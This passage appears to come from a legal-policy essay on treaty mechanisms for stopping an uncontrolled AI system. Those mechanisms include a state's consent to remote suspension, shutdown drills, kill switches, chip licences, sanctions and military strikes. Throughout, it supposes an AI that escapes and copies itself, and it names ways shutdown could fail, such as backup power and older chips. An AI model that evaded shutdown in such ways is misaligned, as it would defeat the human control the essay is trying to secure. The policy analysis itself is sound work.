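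Such a rule is easier to defend than a ban on revocation, since A can still withdraw its consent and agrees only to prove the withdrawal in a set way. The rule could still fail if A's refusal were obvious. For example, if the prime minister refused live on television, surrounded by the cabinet, a lawyer who thinks that revocation needs no particular form would say that A had withdrawn its consent, and would have a strong argument if the intervention were a strike.

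### Giving A the first duty

Nearly all governments have accepted a duty to admit inspectors by joining the Chemical Weapons Convention, but no challenge inspection has tested whether an unwilling government would comply. The reason to give state A the first duty in an AI emergency is that its own officials can lawfully enter the data centre, if domestic law lets them, whichever view of advance consent is correct.

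Domestic law may often not let a government carry out a treaty duty to shut down an AI system quickly. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut the electricity to an escaped AI system quickly. If the companies involved did not act voluntarily, officials would realistically have to go through the courts. They might also struggle to find the computers. Cutting grid power might not be enough either, since in two recent events on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost their connection to the grid. If A had the same problems, its prime minister could sincerely accept the duty and still be in breach of it three hours later.

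Colgan and colleagues add that current American proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to stop it. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, finds even the first question unsettled, because it is unclear who would trigger a kill switch, what it would turn off and when its use would be justified. The engineering is more familiar, since emergency shutdown systems are standard in industrial safety, for example at refineries and chemical plants, as Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) note in *AI Kill Switches*.

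The treaty should therefore oblige A to prepare before any emergency. A would give a named official the legal power to order a shutdown, keep a register of large data centres and fit equipment that also disconnects backup power. Governments neglect such duties when nobody checks. For example, 51 states have not designated an entry point for chemical weapons inspectors. Regular drills with foreign observers would show whether A's shutdown takes minutes or hours. Observing drills is also the best use of inspectors, who cannot arrive in time once an emergency has begun. The observers' presence might also make A less likely to refuse later, because its officials would know that others had seen the system work.

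### Making consent irrevocable for a fixed period

State A could agree that its consent to remote suspension will last until twelve months after it gives notice of withdrawal, even if its government objects in the meantime. The ICSID Convention shows that states will accept irrevocable consent when the consequence is a legal award against them. Such wording would also give the treaty the specific terms on withdrawing consent that Arsanjani and Reisman look for.

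Proposals differ on how long a state should have to wait before leaving a treaty. Scher and colleagues chose twelve months. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) recommends four months for an agreement that caps the computing power used to train AI. Finke considers a state outside the agreement that has just acquired enough chips to catch up. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members would need to be free of the cap within that time to stay ahead. He also warns that members are more likely to break an agreement that leaves them too little sovereignty.

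Finke's reasoning applies to limits on development but hardly to emergencies, because letting an agency suspend an uncontrolled system does not stop A from competing. A treaty could therefore set two withdrawal periods, for example releasing A from the cap on development after four months but from its consent to emergency suspension only after a year. This would prevent a government from leaving quickly to protect a dangerous system, without holding it to the cap for long when it thinks it is falling behind.

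Irrevocable consent would settle whether the agency may act, but A could still disconnect the agency. Scher and colleagues mention several technical ways to make withdrawal harder but do not include them in their draft. The United States and China could install switches that let each shut down the other's chip clusters. Manufacturers could build chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing the chips' licences. States could also place important hardware in third countries.

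Licences fit an emergency clause well. When A objected at 10.00, the other parties would decline to renew them, which they could do from their own territory without sending commands to A's computers. A would have agreed to this when it bought the chips. But a month-long licence would be useless in an hour-long emergency, and frequent renewals would make A's hospitals and banks depend on foreign approval all day. Criminals who stole the keys could turn off computers that were working properly. The scheme would also fail if the system had already copied itself to older chips that do not need licences.

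An irrevocable clause may achieve much less for a military strike. A precise trigger might answer Gaja's objection to general permissions, but lawyers such as Corten would reject any wording because they think force needs A's consent at the time it is used. Hathaway and colleagues would probably consider the clause valid, so the legal basis for bombing the data centre would be disputed.

Including the strike could also invalidate the rest of the treaty. If permission for the strike conflicts with a peremptory norm, then on a strict reading of the Vienna Convention the whole treaty is void, including A's duty to shut the system down and the agency's power to suspend it. The drafters should put any permission for force in a separate treaty, so that the other measures remain binding if that permission is void.

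The parties could also promise in advance to vote for a Security Council resolution authorising action once the agency confirmed the trigger. If the United States and China had both joined, that promise would cover two of the five vetoes, though either state might still break it. Article 53(1) of the Charter would probably not apply to a worldwide agency, because it is not a regional organisation, but the general ban on force would. If the Council authorised the strike, the argument over A's consent would no longer matter.

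### What penalties for refusal could do

If A's refusal breaks the treaty, the other parties can respond without claiming a right to attack. The draft by Scher and colleagues lets the Executive Council call for sanctions against a violator and require it to accept extra monitoring or give up AI hardware. None of this would stop a system that is copying itself at 10.00. Penalties can work only beforehand, by making the prime minister less willing to refuse, and they will do that better if they are automatic. For example, exports of AI chips to A could stop on the day of the refusal, and money that A had deposited abroad could go to people harmed by the system.

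One response that could also help during the emergency is for the other parties to disconnect their own networks from the data centre, which they can do without touching anything in A. This would put pressure on A and might slow the system's spread, though it would do little about copies that had already left the country. The parties should prepare this measure whatever they decide about intervention, because it needs hardly any consent from A.

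Automatic penalties are unfair to a government that refuses because the agency has made a mistake. The treaty could require the return of A's deposit, with interest, if independent engineers later found that the trigger had not occurred. Penalties also work badly against a country that makes most of its own chips and can do without foreign suppliers.

### Whether powerful states would sign, and the risk of pretexts

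The United States and China have the most reason to avoid such a treaty, because much of the world's most advanced AI runs on their territory. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist, and they give both countries vetoes partly because no agreement could work without them. With those vetoes, Article XII would mainly threaten other states. Nobody is likely to bomb a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons, even if that country had consented by treaty.

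A second reason for reluctance is that states want to remain free to operate abroad. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) describes a trade-off in how states argue about sovereignty over computers, where a stricter rule gives a state more protection from foreign intrusion but less freedom to carry out its own operations. A state with strong cyber forces may see little point in a treaty that opens its data centres to others and gives it abilities it already has.

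Powerful states have sometimes accepted intrusive rules when they feared a danger enough. Finke thinks governments accepted nuclear inspections because they believed nuclear war was an unacceptable risk, and he assumes a similar belief about AI. But nuclear inspectors have never had the power to attack the sites they inspect. The comparison makes it plausible that powerful states might one day accept drills, monitoring and perhaps remote suspension on equal terms, but it gives no reason to expect them to accept foreign strikes. If they accept none of these measures, the treaty will not cover the places where a dangerous system is most likely to appear.

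The other objection is that states would invent AI emergencies to justify attacks they wanted for other reasons. In January 2026 American forces raided Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* condemns the attempt to present the raid as law enforcement. Washington did not need an intervention clause to act, so leaving one out of an AI treaty would not prevent such raids. A clause could still make them easier to justify, particularly if the evidence of an emergency was technical and secret.

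To limit this risk, the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues prohibits using Protective Actions as a pretext for regime change or for taking territory. It also requires the acting state to publish its reasons and to stop once the threat has ended. But that state may delay publication for security reasons, and the Executive Council reviews the attack only afterwards. The Council needs consensus, so the United States or China could probably block a finding against itself.

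An independent technical panel, with no members from the acting state or from A, could confirm that the trigger had been met before anyone used force. This would probably not delay a strike by much, because the panel could examine the evidence during the hours governments need to choose a target and move aircraft or missiles into range. The remote suspension would go ahead without waiting for the panel.
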